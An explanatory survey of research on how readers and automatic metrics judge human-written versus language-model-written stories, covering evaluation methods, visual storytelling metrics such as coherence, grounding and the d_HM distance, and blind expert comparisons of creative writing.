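# When and why people prefer human-written stories to machine-written ones, and what automatic metrics miss

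## What is being compared, and how story quality is measured

Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can write short stories that read fluently. Researchers compare these stories with human ones by asking people to judge them and by calculating scores from the text. The two methods can disagree when a human story and a machine story get almost the same automatic scores but readers clearly prefer one of them. Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024), in *Not (yet) the whole story*, found this pattern in stories written for sequences of photographs, where people chose the human story far more often than the machine's.

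Trained readers, meaning people with professional or academic training in writing or literature, have mostly preferred human stories to those of models working from instructions alone. General readers, recruited without regard to such training, often prefer the machine's stories. Both groups have preferred the writing of some models that were further trained on one author's books. A result therefore means little unless we know which model was used, how long the text was, and what kinds of readers and human writers were involved.

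### Who writes the two stories

In the photo-sequence research, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the human stories. Each worker picked five photographs from an album and wrote a five-sentence story to go with them. One story, about a barbecue, ends with "lots of people were happy, and there was a lot of beer too". A model that matches these stories has matched quick paid work by people who may have no interest in fiction.

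Other studies used more accomplished writers. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) used twelve human stories, all by professional authors, in a collection whose stories averaged 1,400 words. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words and set no time limit. These writers imitated famous authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. Readers therefore compared a machine excerpt with a graduate writer's imitation of Atwood, for example, and used Atwood's own passage only as the standard for judging style.

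The same experiment used the two usual ways of getting a story from a model, prompting and fine-tuning. A prompted model receives instructions, sometimes with examples, but no further training for the task. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon gave three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same brief as the human writers, which contained twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a plot outline. A fine-tuned model is an existing model trained further on a chosen set of texts, in this case the complete works of a single author.

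Because both sides received an outline, the experiment tested how they told events more than how they invented them. Narrative scholars have long separated the two. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) calls the events in chronological order the "fabula" and the way a text presents them the "discourse". Readers can learn a good deal about a writer's discourse from a short excerpt with its events supplied, but very little about whether the writer can build a plot.

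### Ways of asking people

In a pairwise choice, an annotator (a person asked to rate or compare texts for a study) reads two stories and picks the better one. Some studies allow ties and others don't, which changes the results. If 45 of 100 annotators prefer the human story, 15 prefer the machine's and 40 see no difference, the human story leads three to one among those with a preference. If ties aren't allowed and the 40 undecided annotators split evenly, the count becomes 65 to 35, which is less than two to one. Both figures are correct, but readers have to account for the difference when comparing the two kinds of study.

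A choice between two stories shows which one a reader prefers, but not by how much or whether either is good. The system that wins most pairs also isn't necessarily better overall. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that people may still prefer the other system if the frequent winner occasionally fails catastrophically.

On a rating scale, annotators mark each story on its own, commonly from 1 to 5. Ratings can show that both stories are poor, and researchers can collect separate marks for fluency, plot or interest. Averaging the marks causes problems, however. One annotator may never go above 3 while another never goes below it, and the step from 1 to 2 may feel larger than the step from 4 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that averaging can even reverse a preference. For example, a reader might have a precise opinion of each story between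 0 and 5 and round it up to a whole mark. Two stories by system X, each worth 3.0, get 3 and 3. Two by system Y, worth 2.1 and 3.1, get 3 and 4. X is better on average, at 3.0 against 2.6, but Y has the higher average rating, at 3.5 against 3. Such a reversal can happen only when the systems are close in quality, but close comparisons are common.

To look for the problem in practice, the same researchers collected five-point ratings for human text and for stories from four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Based on earlier work, they expected five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. The ratings showed two of these, and placed human text significantly below the largest model, which the researchers thought was probably an error. They then had annotators read a sample from each of two systems and estimate how likely they were to prefer one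 over the other, and this method produced all five expected results.

Most direct tests of comparison against rating come from outside fiction. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with ties allowed in the comparisons. Agreement between the experts' rankings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Ratings were still useful because they tied the ranking to a meaningful scale. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that people agreed more when comparing captions than when rating them. It is uncertain whether the gap is as large for stories, which take longer to read and hold in mind.

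A rubric is a fixed list of questions about a text. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight creative writing specialists to propose criteria, and from these developed 14 yes/no tests of creativity. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts on each story, and each story's score was the number of tests it passed. A rubric can show where a story is weak, such as in its originality, while a single overall choice between stories cannot. But the score depends on which tests are on the list, and weighting them equally treats every fault as equally serious, even though a reader may remember a story that fails several tests better than one that passes them.

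Free-text reasons can reveal what a list of criteria leaves out. In the 2025 experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues required readers to justify every choice in two or three sentences that pointed to evidence in the text. Two of the three trained readers who judged one machine-written excerpt separately objected to a comparison with an overcooked spaghetti noodle, a detail that a rating from 1 to 5 would not have captured. Reasons also help researchers find annotators who click at random or use a chatbot to do the task. They are weaker evidence of what caused a preference, because people can like a story first and look for an explanation afterwards.

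### Blind evaluation and agreement

In a blind evaluation, annotators judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them, so that their opinions of AI don't affect their judgements of the text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which compares the judgements of 28 expert writers and 131 lay readers, hides authorship for this reason. The size of this bias is uncertain. In *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment on short fiction, labels naming a human or an AI author made no reliable difference to ratings. Annotators in a blind evaluation can also still guess whether a text was written by a person or a machine.

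Ratings can depend on who the annotators are and how the stories are presented to them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites evidence that crowd workers tend to judge a text's form more than its content. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reports that in earlier research, crowd workers who rated human and machine stories in separate batches showed no preference for the human ones, while English teachers clearly preferred them even in separate batches. The machine stories in that research came from GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, so the finding is better evidence of how annotators differ than of how well machines write.

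Annotator agreement measures how often people reach the same verdict on the same text. Raw percentages flatter, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agree on 80 percent of choices where chance would give 50 percent, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. The experts who applied the 14 creativity tests had a moderate average kappa of 0.41 on individual tests. Their totals for whole stories agreed better, with a correlation of 0.69, so the total is more dependable than any single answer.

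General readers often agree with one another much less. In the 2025 experiment, their kappa for writing quality was 0.08 when the machine text came from prompted models, against 0.41 for the trained readers. Hundreds of people can disagree about almost every pair and still prefer one kind of story overall, but the group's average is then a poor guide to what any one of them will like.

### Reading an odds ratio

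Several studies report preferences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. Suppose 60 of 100 readers choose a machine story over a human one. The odds of choosing the machine story are 60/40, or 1.5, and the odds of choosing the human story are 40/60, or about 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. An even split would give 1, and a majority for the human story would give less than 1.

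The odds ratio in this example is 2.25, but readers chose the machine story only 1.5 times as often as the human one. The gap between the two figures widens as preferences grow stronger. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon calculated their odds ratios in this way, entering every judgement twice, once for each excerpt. The machine's share of choices is √OR / (√OR + 1), where OR is the odds ratio. For trained readers judging the style of fine-tuned models, they report an odds ratio of 8.16. Its square root is about 2.86, and 2.86/3.86 is 74 percent. These readers strongly preferred the machine's excerpts, but they chose them nearly three times as often as the human ones, not eight times.

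Odds ratios can also be misread in medicine. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* describes a drug trial in which 59 percent of treated patients improved, against 26 percent on placebo. The odds ratio was 4.0, but treated patients were only 2.2 times as likely to improve. The square-root rule does not apply here because the trial compared two separate groups of patients.

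### Two families of automatic metric

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so researchers also score stories automatically. *The Next Chapter* (2023), a study of machine storytelling, divides these scores into two types. Reference-based metrics compare a story with a human-written model answer. For example, BLEU, which was first used in machine translation, counts the words and short runs of words that the two texts share. Reference-free metrics need no model answer. A simple one measures repetition by dividing the number of words that two sentences have in common by the number of different words across both. "The dog ran" and "The dog barked" share two of four different words, so their overlap is one half.

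Word overlap makes some sense in translation, where the source text limits what a good answer can be. Stories have no such limit. Take this as the model answer for a pair of photographs:

> The boy dropped his ice cream. His sister gave him hers.

One program writes "A child's cone fell on the pavement. The girl beside him handed over her own." The events are the same as in the model answer and the prose is sound, but only two of the fifteen words match. Another writes "The boy dropped his sister. His ice cream gave him hers." This is nonsense, but all of its words and eight of its ten two-word sequences appear in the model answer. A metric of this type would score the second story far higher.

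Newer reference-based metrics compare numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words, so they can score the paraphrase fairly. They are less suited to scoring a third writer who looks at the same photographs and tells a good story about the ice cream seller. So Yang and Jin (2024), in *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, conclude that reference-free metrics may suit stories better. Such metrics would have to cover the many qualities listed in their survey, from grammar and relevance to empathy and surprise. Yang and Jin class several of these, including interest and character development, as partly matters of personal taste.

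### Local coherence and overarching plot

Coherence is among the qualities that programs measure most often, and the word covers two different things. Local coherence is how well each sentence follows from those before it. An overarching plot is a line of events that joins the whole story into one development. A text can have the first without the second:

> Mara took the early train to the coast. The train was nearly empty, so she found a seat by the window. Through the window she watched the fields turn into marsh. The marsh was full of white birds. The birds rose as the train went by.

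Every sentence picks up something from its neighbour, and nothing comes of any of it. The passage could stop after any full stop, or continue for another page about the birds. Compare:

> Mara took the early train to the coast to scatter her father's ashes, which she kept in a biscuit tin. A boy across the aisle asked for a biscuit. She told him the tin was empty. On the beach she opened it and found shortbread. She ate a piece facing the sea, then caught the train home to fetch her father.

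Here the boy's request matters only once the tin is open, three sentences after the tin first appears. The last line responds to the purpose stated in the first. Without the opening sentence, the rest would not make sense.

The coherence score that Surikuchi and colleagues used comes from a language model trained to recognise the correct order of sentences. For each sentence, the model estimates the probability that it follows the text so far, and the score is the average of these probabilities. Both passages about Mara could score well, because the calculation doesn't measure whether the events lead to anything. The shortbread might even lower the second passage's score, since everything before it suggests ashes.

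## Visual storytelling: close scores, but people choose the human story

Visual storytelling means writing a short story that fits a sequence of images. Surikuchi and colleagues scored human and machine stories for coherence, repetition and fit with the images, then had five people compare the stories in pairs.

### The photographs and the stories

The stories came from VIST, a widely used 2016 dataset of about 10,000 photo albums from Flickr and about 50,000 human stories. *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* (Passadakis, Song and Gatt, 2025) reports that the five-sentence human stories in the test set average 58.9 words. A story that short has room for only one small incident, and the barbecue story quoted earlier has none.

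VIST also contains plain captions, which describe what is visible in the photographs. In *Visual Storytelling via Predicting Anchor Word Embeddings in the Stories*, Zhang, Hu and Sha (2020) found 1,505 different adverbs in the stories and only 286 in the captions. The stories also had more verbs and fewer nouns, and at least 40 percent of their words never appeared in the captions. Story writers add feelings, motives and events that happened between photographs, so even a good story contains words that match nothing in the images.

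### How the three scores work

Visual grounding is how much a story is about the things its images show. *GROOViST* (Surikuchi, Pezzelle and Fernández, 2023) introduced the metric used for the grounding score. A program picks out the noun phrases in the story, such as "the fire pit" and "hot dogs", and the regions of the photographs that contain objects. CLIP, a model that estimates how well a piece of text matches a picture, then compares the phrases with the regions. Phrases that match poorly lower the score, and concrete phrases such as "hot dogs" count for more than abstract ones such as "a great time". The metric then combines and rescales the results into one number. It doesn't require stories to follow the order of the photographs, so a writer can leave the beer in the first picture until the last sentence.

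The grounding metric's stated range is −1 to 1, but several scores printed with the example stories are higher, up to 1.661. Either the stated range is wrong or the printed scores come from before the final rescaling. The printed scores can still show which of two stories is better grounded, but they are harder to combine with scores that never go above 1.

The other two scores are adapted from RoViST, a 2022 set of metrics for visual stories. Coherence is the average of sentence probabilities described above. The repetition score uses the word overlap explained earlier, both between and within sentences. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a high repetition score means little repetition.

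### The distance from a human story

It isn't obvious what the ideal value of these scores would be. A story with perfect grounding might be a list of objects, and one that never repeated a word would sound strange. Surikuchi and colleagues therefore used the human story for the same photographs as the target. Their human-model distance, d_HM, is the average gap between the two stories' scores:

d_HM = (|C_H − C_M| + |G_H − G_M| + |R_H − R_M|) / 3

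C, G and R are the scores for coherence, grounding and repetition, and H and M are the human and machine stories. A distance of 0 means the stories have identical scores. The vertical bars denote absolute values, so a machine story is penalized as much for being more coherent than the human one as for being less coherent.

The researchers tested five models. Three of them, AREL, GLAC Net and TAPM, were built for visual storytelling between 2018 and 2021. The other two, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, are general-purpose models that process both images and text, and they had no extra training for the task. The researchers gave LLaVA the five photographs side by side as a single picture and told it to write a story of exactly five sentences. BLIP-2 produced nothing when prompted this way, so they had it write one sentence at a time.

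For the barbecue photographs, the printed scores give these distances:

| Story | Coherence | Grounding | Repetition | d_HM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 0.993 | 0.933 | 0.968 | – |
| TAPM | 0.992 | 0.597 | 0.938 | 0.122 |
| LLaVA | 0.999 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.164 |
| GLAC Net | 0.974 | 0.336 | 0.960 | 0.208 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.294 | 1.024 | 0.884 | 0.291 |
| AREL | 0.562 | 0.348 | 0.670 | 0.438 |

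LLaVA's story differs from the human one by 0.006 in coherence, 0.359 in grounding and 0.127 in repetition, an average of 0.164. TAPM's story differs by 0.001, 0.336 and 0.030 on the same measures, an average of 0.122.

Grounding accounts for 73 percent of LLaVA's distance and 92 percent of TAPM's. Averaging three scores equally gives them equal influence only if they vary by similar amounts, and among the better stories here, grounding varies much more than the other two. The four stories by people, TAPM, LLaVA and GLAC Net all have coherence scores between 0.974 and 0.999, even though GLAC Net's story includes the sentence "they played some fire".

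BLIP-2's text has the most human-like grounding in the table, but it is a string of captions about people drinking beer, talking on phones and cooking a hot dog on a stick. Its low coherence score keeps it near the bottom, so in this case combining the two scores works better than using grounding alone. AREL's story, which comes last, contains four statements that people had a great time and has blank markers in place of several words.

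Over the whole VIST test set, Surikuchi and colleagues found the smallest distance for LLaVA, with TAPM only slightly behind, although LLaVA is about 50 times larger. They then tried to improve TAPM, which originally wrote its stories with the smallest version of GPT-2, by replacing its parts. Using the much larger Llama 2 instead of GPT-2 brought coherence and repetition closer to the human scores, while using a newer image model brought grounding closer. Making both changes hardly improved on the original. The version with Llama 2 roughly equalled LLaVA on VIST and beat it on Visual Writing Prompts, a second dataset in which crowd workers wrote stories for sequences of five to ten film frames.

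The researchers describe the best models' stories as very close to human levels on the three scores, but two people writing about the same photographs would also get different scores. Without knowing how much scores usually vary between human stories, we can't tell whether the machine stories fall within the normal human range. VIST would allow that comparison because it has two to five human stories for each set of photographs.

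### The human comparison

For the human test, the researchers took 100 stories by LLaVA and 100 by TAPM with Llama 2, and paired each with the human story for the same photographs. Five volunteers with no connection to the project judged the pairs. They saw the photographs and two stories, labelled only S1 and S2, and could answer that S1 was better, S2 was better, both were similarly fine or both were similarly bad. According to the instructions, a better story might be more natural, more engaging or more closely related to the images.

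LLaVA's story won 16.6 percent of the time and TAPM's won 6.2 percent. The figures for the human stories are less clear. The researchers write that people preferred the human story slightly more often against TAPM than against LLaVA, but they give the percentages in the opposite order, as "46% vs 57%". They also say that the results fit LLaVA's slight advantage in d_HM, so the human story probably won 57 percent of comparisons with TAPM and 46 percent of those with LLaVA.

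The conclusion is much the same on either reading of the figures. On the likely reading, the human story beat LLaVA's by nearly three to one among judgements that had a winner, and TAPM's by about nine to one. If the figures are the other way round, the ratios are about 3.4 and 7.4 to one. But on the likely reading, annotators saw no difference in more than a third of the comparisons, and the human story won fewer than half of all comparisons with LLaVA, so readers "usually" chose it over LLaVA's only if ties are excluded.

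The percentages are consistent with 500 judgements for each model, of which LLaVA won 83 and TAPM 31. The same five people made all the judgements, so one person's unusual taste could affect a fifth of the results. The researchers call the test small and accept that more annotators and stories might produce a different pattern. They also note that both of their datasets are in English and centred on Western culture.

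Machine stories that annotators judged similar in quality to the human version had a smaller average distance (d_HM) than those that lost to it. For TAPM, the averages were 0.243 for the similar stories and 0.279 for the losing ones, a gap that would occur by chance less than three times in a hundred. For LLaVA, they were 0.226 and 0.240, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

So d_HM ranked the models as people did, but it did little to predict which of the better model's stories people would like. Similarly, the number of misspellings may be a fair guide to the quality of an essay when writers are careless. Once everyone uses a spellchecker, counting misspellings no longer helps a teacher grade the essays, though they still differ in quality. If newer models match human coherence, grounding and repetition even more closely, d_HM should become less useful for the same reason.

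The LLaVA result alone doesn't prove this. Its gap was in the expected direction, and a test with only 100 stories could easily miss a real difference of 0.014.

### What the annotators said they looked for

After the test, the researchers asked the annotators which properties had made them choose one story over another. The answers included world knowledge, an overarching plot, emotion and creativity. The published summary says that "some annotators" used world knowledge and that they "generally" preferred emotional language, but it gives no numbers. The annotators were also recalling a long series of choices, and they may have remembered the striking pairs better than the ordinary ones. The paper includes three of the pairs as examples, which illustrate what the answers could mean but not how often each reason mattered.

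The value of an overarching plot is clearest in a pair of stories about an office party. In the human story, a business holds its winter party at a hotel. The young workers sit at one end of the table and the older ones at the other, but both groups stay until closing time. The machine story begins "in the first image, a man stands in awe" and then describes a dinner party, a restaurant kitchen, a family meal and a banquet hall. No character appears twice, and nothing in one scene affects another.

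All five annotators preferred the human story, although the coherence scores were almost the same (0.999 for the human story and 0.996 for the machine's). The machine text describes five pictures one by one, and each sentence plausibly follows the last, which seems to be enough for a high coherence score. Its grounding score was much higher than the human story's (1.576 against 0.827), as we might expect from a text of this kind. A metric that treated more grounding as better would have chosen the machine story. The d_HM distance between the two texts is 0.255, nearly all of it due to the machine text's extra grounding, so the distance is some evidence that the machine text is more like a set of captions.

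However, phrases in the example such as "the second image" break the illusion of a story and make it easy to guess which text a machine wrote. Annotators might have disliked them even in a text with a plot. Without those phrases, the text would still be five unrelated scenes, but the vote might not have been unanimous.

The stated reason for including one pair of stories, about a meal, is emotion. In one, the table is set, the guests admire the decorations, the food is delicious, and people make a wish and have dessert. In the other, a couple describe their first meal after getting married, praise the roses and the cakes, and end by saying that "this was literally the icing on the cake". Every annotator chose the couple's story.

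The figure doesn't label the human story, but every pair had one human and one machine story, and the list of events about the dinner party reads much like TAPM's other stories, so the couple's story is probably the human one. It did worse on all three scores: 0.504 against 0.956 for coherence, 0.815 against 1.341 for grounding and 0.901 against 0.938 for repetition. Its coherence score is even lower than the 0.562 for AREL's barbecue story with the missing words.

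It is hard to attribute people's preference for the couple's story to emotion alone, because the dinner-party story also mentions an emotion when it calls its guests "amazed". But we don't know who the guests are or why they are there, so their amazement means little. The couple's story has a narrator, an occasion that explains all five photographs and a joke at the end. A researcher could test emotion separately by keeping that structure and removing only the expressions of feeling.

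The Halloween pair illustrates both world knowledge and creativity. In the first story, people are carving pumpkins, the narrator has bought food and the house is decorated. The second begins "the pumpkin was angry. someone had stolen all of his seeds." The pumpkin waits for nightfall, enters the house to take revenge and leaves no survivors.

Four of the five annotators either preferred the first story or rated the one about the pumpkin's revenge as bad. The revenge story is probably the human one, although the figure labels the pair as an example of hallucination, meaning content that a model invents without support from its input. Each pair again had one human and one machine story, and the plain account of carving and decorations is much closer to TAPM's style than the story of a murderous pumpkin. If so, most of the annotators rejected a person's joke about someone scooping out a pumpkin.

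The revenge story has most of what annotators said they wanted: a plot in which the theft leads to the ending, a character with a strong emotion, and an original idea. But it isn't plausible, because pumpkins don't take revenge. Four annotators seem to have given more weight to their knowledge of the world than to the story's creativity. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they allowed stories to be imaginative "within reason", and an annotator could fairly decide that a massacre by a pumpkin was outside that limit. Someone who suspected that a machine had written the story might also take the joke for a mistake.

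The scores can't explain why annotators chose the story about the married couple but mostly rejected the pumpkin revenge story. Both were looser and more inventive than their rivals, which were flat and closely tied to the photographs. Both also scored lower on coherence (0.647 against 0.980 for the revenge story) and grounding (0.703 against 1.661), so a program with only these scores would have to treat the two cases alike.

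Human stories don't always have more plot or feeling. LLaVA's barbecue story is 85 words long, and the human one is 35. In LLaVA's story, an overeager friend drops a hot dog into the fire and everyone laughs. In the human story, the fire pit is large and there is plenty of beer. By the annotators' own standards, more happens in LLaVA's story. But some readers will find its ending, which leaves the friends with "only the memories of their fun-filled evening", less appealing than the human story's detail about the beer.

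### Earlier comparisons with human stories

The gap between scores and preferences is older than LLaVA. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues scored human stories on the reference-based metrics of the time. They took one human story from each album and compared it with the other four, as if a machine had written it. Their model and a simpler version of it both scored higher than the human stories on every metric. On BLEU, which here counts matching runs of up to four words, the human stories scored 5.6 and the model scored 11.9.

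Crowd workers then saw three stories for each of 150 photo sequences, one by a person, one by the new model and one by AREL. They chose the human story 57.8 percent of the time, the new model's 19.9 percent and AREL's 18.0 percent, and were unsure the rest of the time. A model trained on thousands of VIST stories probably learns the most common phrases, some of which are likely to appear in any four human stories. A person who writes about something specific shares fewer words with other writers, even when readers prefer the story.

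Human stories did less well in a larger collection of rankings. In *Learning to Rank Visual Stories from Human Ranking Data*, Hsu, Chu and colleagues (2022) combined results from three earlier studies in which five crowd workers ranked each set of stories about the same photographs. The machine story had the better average rank in 38 percent of the pairings between a human story and a machine story.

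Many of these wins were narrow. When the workers split three to two, the machine story won in 45 percent of pairs, which is close to chance. That figure fell to 35 percent when four of the five agreed and 22 percent when all five did. Still, all five workers ranked the machine story higher in 110 pairs, so some of the stories that crowd workers wrote for VIST were evidently easy to beat.

Excluding ties, LLaVA won roughly a quarter of the judgements in 2024, compared with 38 percent of pairs for the earlier systems. This doesn't show that the older models were closer to people, because the judgements were collected differently. Crowd workers had to rank the earlier systems' stories, and the researchers used the average ranks, while the 2024 annotators judged one pair at a time and could call it a draw. The two groups may also have differed in how much care they took. *Plot and Rework* (2021),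 one of the three studies in the collection, paid its workers ten cents for each ranking task.

Hsu and colleagues also looked for faults in about 200 of the stories, two thirds of them by machines. They then measured how closely each fault was related to the workers' rankings. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and a more negative number means that stories with the fault tended to rank lower:

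| Fault | Share of stories | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absurd or incomprehensible sentences | 35.1% | −0.309 |
| Sentences like separate captions | 30.6% | −0.212 |
| Events that don't fit the photographs | 31.3% | −0.191 |
| Repetition | 14.1% | −0.130 |
| Grammatical errors | 18.6% | −0.107 |
| Objects that don't appear in the photographs | 18.6% | −0.067 |

All six correlations are modest, so these faults leave most of the ranking unexplained. Repetition and wrong objects, which are close to what two of the three scores in d_HM measure, correlated only weakly with how people ranked the stories. Absurdity and caption-like sentences correlated more strongly. These two faults resemble the five annotators' complaints about world knowledge and missing plots, which came two years later from different people and a different method. The resemblance is limited, because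 "absurd" here meant a sentence that people couldn't make sense of, and the story of the angry pumpkin is easy to follow.

Grounding mattered more in *Plot and Rework*. When workers chose what they disliked about the worst story in each set, 24.6 percent of the votes went to grounding, while an even split among the six options would have given it about 17 percent. The system's object detector made some obvious mistakes, such as labeling a soccer ball a frisbee. However, the other options were focus, coherence, detail, "shareability" and "humanness", so workers who found the plot boring or the story unemotional could not say so directly, whereas the annotators in 2024 could answer in their own words.

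### Newer models

The survey *Natural Language Generation from Visual Events* (2025) observes that researchers still rely on human judges for visual storytelling because few metrics test the abilities the task requires. Some new systems are nonetheless evaluated with the metrics behind d_HM. *VIST-GPT* (2025), for example, uses RoViST and GROOViST, which it describes as "aligning closely with human judgment". The 2024 results support this claim for ranking models against each other, but they don't support using the same scores to decide whether a model writes as well as people do.

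Tests with human judges can leave that question open too. Passadakis and colleagues had ten people rank stories by seven systems on grounding, coherence, interest, language and overall appeal. One of the team's own systems came first on grounding, and another came first on the other four. But all seven stories in each set were machine-written, so the test couldn't show how any of them would have compared with a human-written story.

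No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison with the vision-language models of 2025 or 2026. The closest is *On the Challenges in Evaluating Visually Grounded Stories* (Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2025), which calculated d_HM for newer models on the film-frame dataset but used no new annotators. Qwen2.5-VL had the smallest distance, at 0.163. The two other general-purpose models, LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL, were at about 0.20, and two versions of TAPM were between 0.22 and 0.24. The researchers then read a random selection of the stories themselves and found that the scores reflected coherence, grounding and repetition reasonably well but missed changes of topic and inconsistencies in the characters and their feelings. *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study by Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, used the same dataset but compared the stories using metrics.

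One set of film frames in the 2025 paper shows a woman in distress, a friend and a bag with money in it. In the human story, the woman has been crying because she has found a job after a long struggle. The money is an advance on her pay, and the two friends go out to eat to celebrate. The prose is clumsy, and a stray name appears halfway through. Qwen2.5-VL's story is much more polished. Emily tells Sarah that someone has betrayed her, and Sarah comforts her. Then Sarah notices the money, which Emily says somebody left behind, and suggests returning it. They go to a restaurant for chili dogs, and the betrayal never comes up again.

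## Blind judgements by writers, editors and critics

The human stories in the photo-sequence tests were short pieces by crowd workers. Panels of trained readers have usually compared models with more accomplished writers, and the results depend on how accomplished those writers were. The best models of 2023 did as well as creative writing students or slightly better, but similar models did much worse than authors published in *The New Yorker*. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the reasons the panels disagreed still matter for newer comparisons.

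### Writing students and twelve models

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, asked twelve language models and five creative writing students to imitate John Kennedy Toole's style in an epic account of single combat between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. The researchers invented this scene so that the models were unlikely to have seen anything like it in training. Each model wrote five stories, averaging 379 words, and each student wrote one.

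Ten creative writing students with marking experience then scored the stories out of ten on each of ten criteria. They knew that some stories were machine-written but not which ones. The acknowledgements list only ten volunteers for both writing and marking, so some markers had probably written one of the five human stories.

| Writer | Total (out of 100) | Readability | Originality | Dark humour | Epic genre |
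|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 80.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Claude 1.2 | 74.4 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Students | 70.1 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Bing Chat | 69.5 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Alpaca (lowest) | 32.1 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

The students came first for originality, but their lead over GPT-4, Claude and Bing Chat was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 had the highest total, but a test on the totals found no significant difference between the students and any of the six best models. When the researchers pooled the marks for all ten criteria, GPT-4 came out significantly ahead. That test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats the ten marks one person gives to a story as independent opinions.

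Two criteria specific to the assignment, command of the epic genre and description of the fight, accounted for more than half of GPT-4's ten-point lead. On the five general criteria (readability, narrative technique, presentation, plot and originality), GPT-4 scored 41.7 out of 50 and the students 37.6.

The markers agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.48. However, there were only five human-written stories, with two markers each. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a later reanalysis of several such datasets, also lists this limitation.

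### Fourteen tests of creativity

*Art or Artifice?*, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, compared models with much stronger human writing. Its twelve human stories appeared in *The New Yorker* between 2020 and 2023, and their writers included Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised the plot of each story in one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a new story from that sentence. The first drafts were often 20 to 50 percent too short, so the researchers asked the models repeatedly, up to 20 times, to expand them until they were within 200 words of the original's length.

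The ten judges were four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with master's degrees in fiction or poetry. They read, in random order, the four stories that shared a plot, without knowing how many were machine-written. They applied the 14 tests to each story, explained every answer, and then ranked the four by preference.

The researchers grouped the tests under four headings from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which date from 1966 and measure how many ideas people produce and how varied, unusual and detailed those ideas are. The headings have different meanings when applied to a finished story. "Fluency", for instance, covers storytelling technique, not grammar. The table gives the average share of tests passed under each heading.

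| Group | What the tests ask about | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fluency (5 tests) | Pacing; balance of scene and summary; literary devices; an earned ending; a unified whole | 10.5% | 38.3% | 44.4% | 91.7% |
| Flexibility (3) | Convincing perspectives; balance of inner life and action; surprising but fitting turns | 12.0% | 18.5% | 28.7% | 84.3% |
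| Originality (3) | A new idea; freedom from cliché; original form | 1.9% | 24.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Elaboration (3) | A believable setting; developed characters; subtext | 9.3% | 23.2% | 26.9% | 81.5% |
| All 14 | | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% |

The judges ranked the *New Yorker* story first 89 percent of the time. Claude's story came first in three of the four remaining rankings.

Subtext, or meaning below the surface of the story, showed one of the widest gaps between the *New Yorker* stories and the machine-written ones. The *New Yorker* stories passed this test 88.9 percent of the time, GPT-4's 11.1 percent and Claude's 5.6 percent. The gap was narrower for coherence, where the *New Yorker* stories passed 91.7 percent of the time and Claude's 55.6 percent. For coherence, the judges decided whether the parts of a story form a unified and satisfying whole, which is closer to a test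 of overall plot than of local coherence. Even the *New Yorker* stories failed the character test in nearly four out of ten judgements.

Agreement between the experts varied by test. Kappa was 0.66 for both subtext and original ideas, but only 0.27 for coherence and for the balance of scene and summary. Six of the 14 tests reached 0.4, the minimum that *CreativityPrism* (2025) required when it reused some of the tests with an AI judge.

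The experts' stronger agreement on total scores was measured across all 48 stories, so much of it may come from their shared view that the *New Yorker* stories were better than the rest. It is weaker evidence that they would rank several good stories, or several poor ones, similarly.

### How the experts told the stories apart

Some of the judges later described how they had recognised the machine stories, and several mentioned the endings. One said that a machine story would widen in scope as it finished, moving from its characters to their legacy and the wider community. Another complained that the action kept falling after the climax, then levelled off until the story finally stopped.

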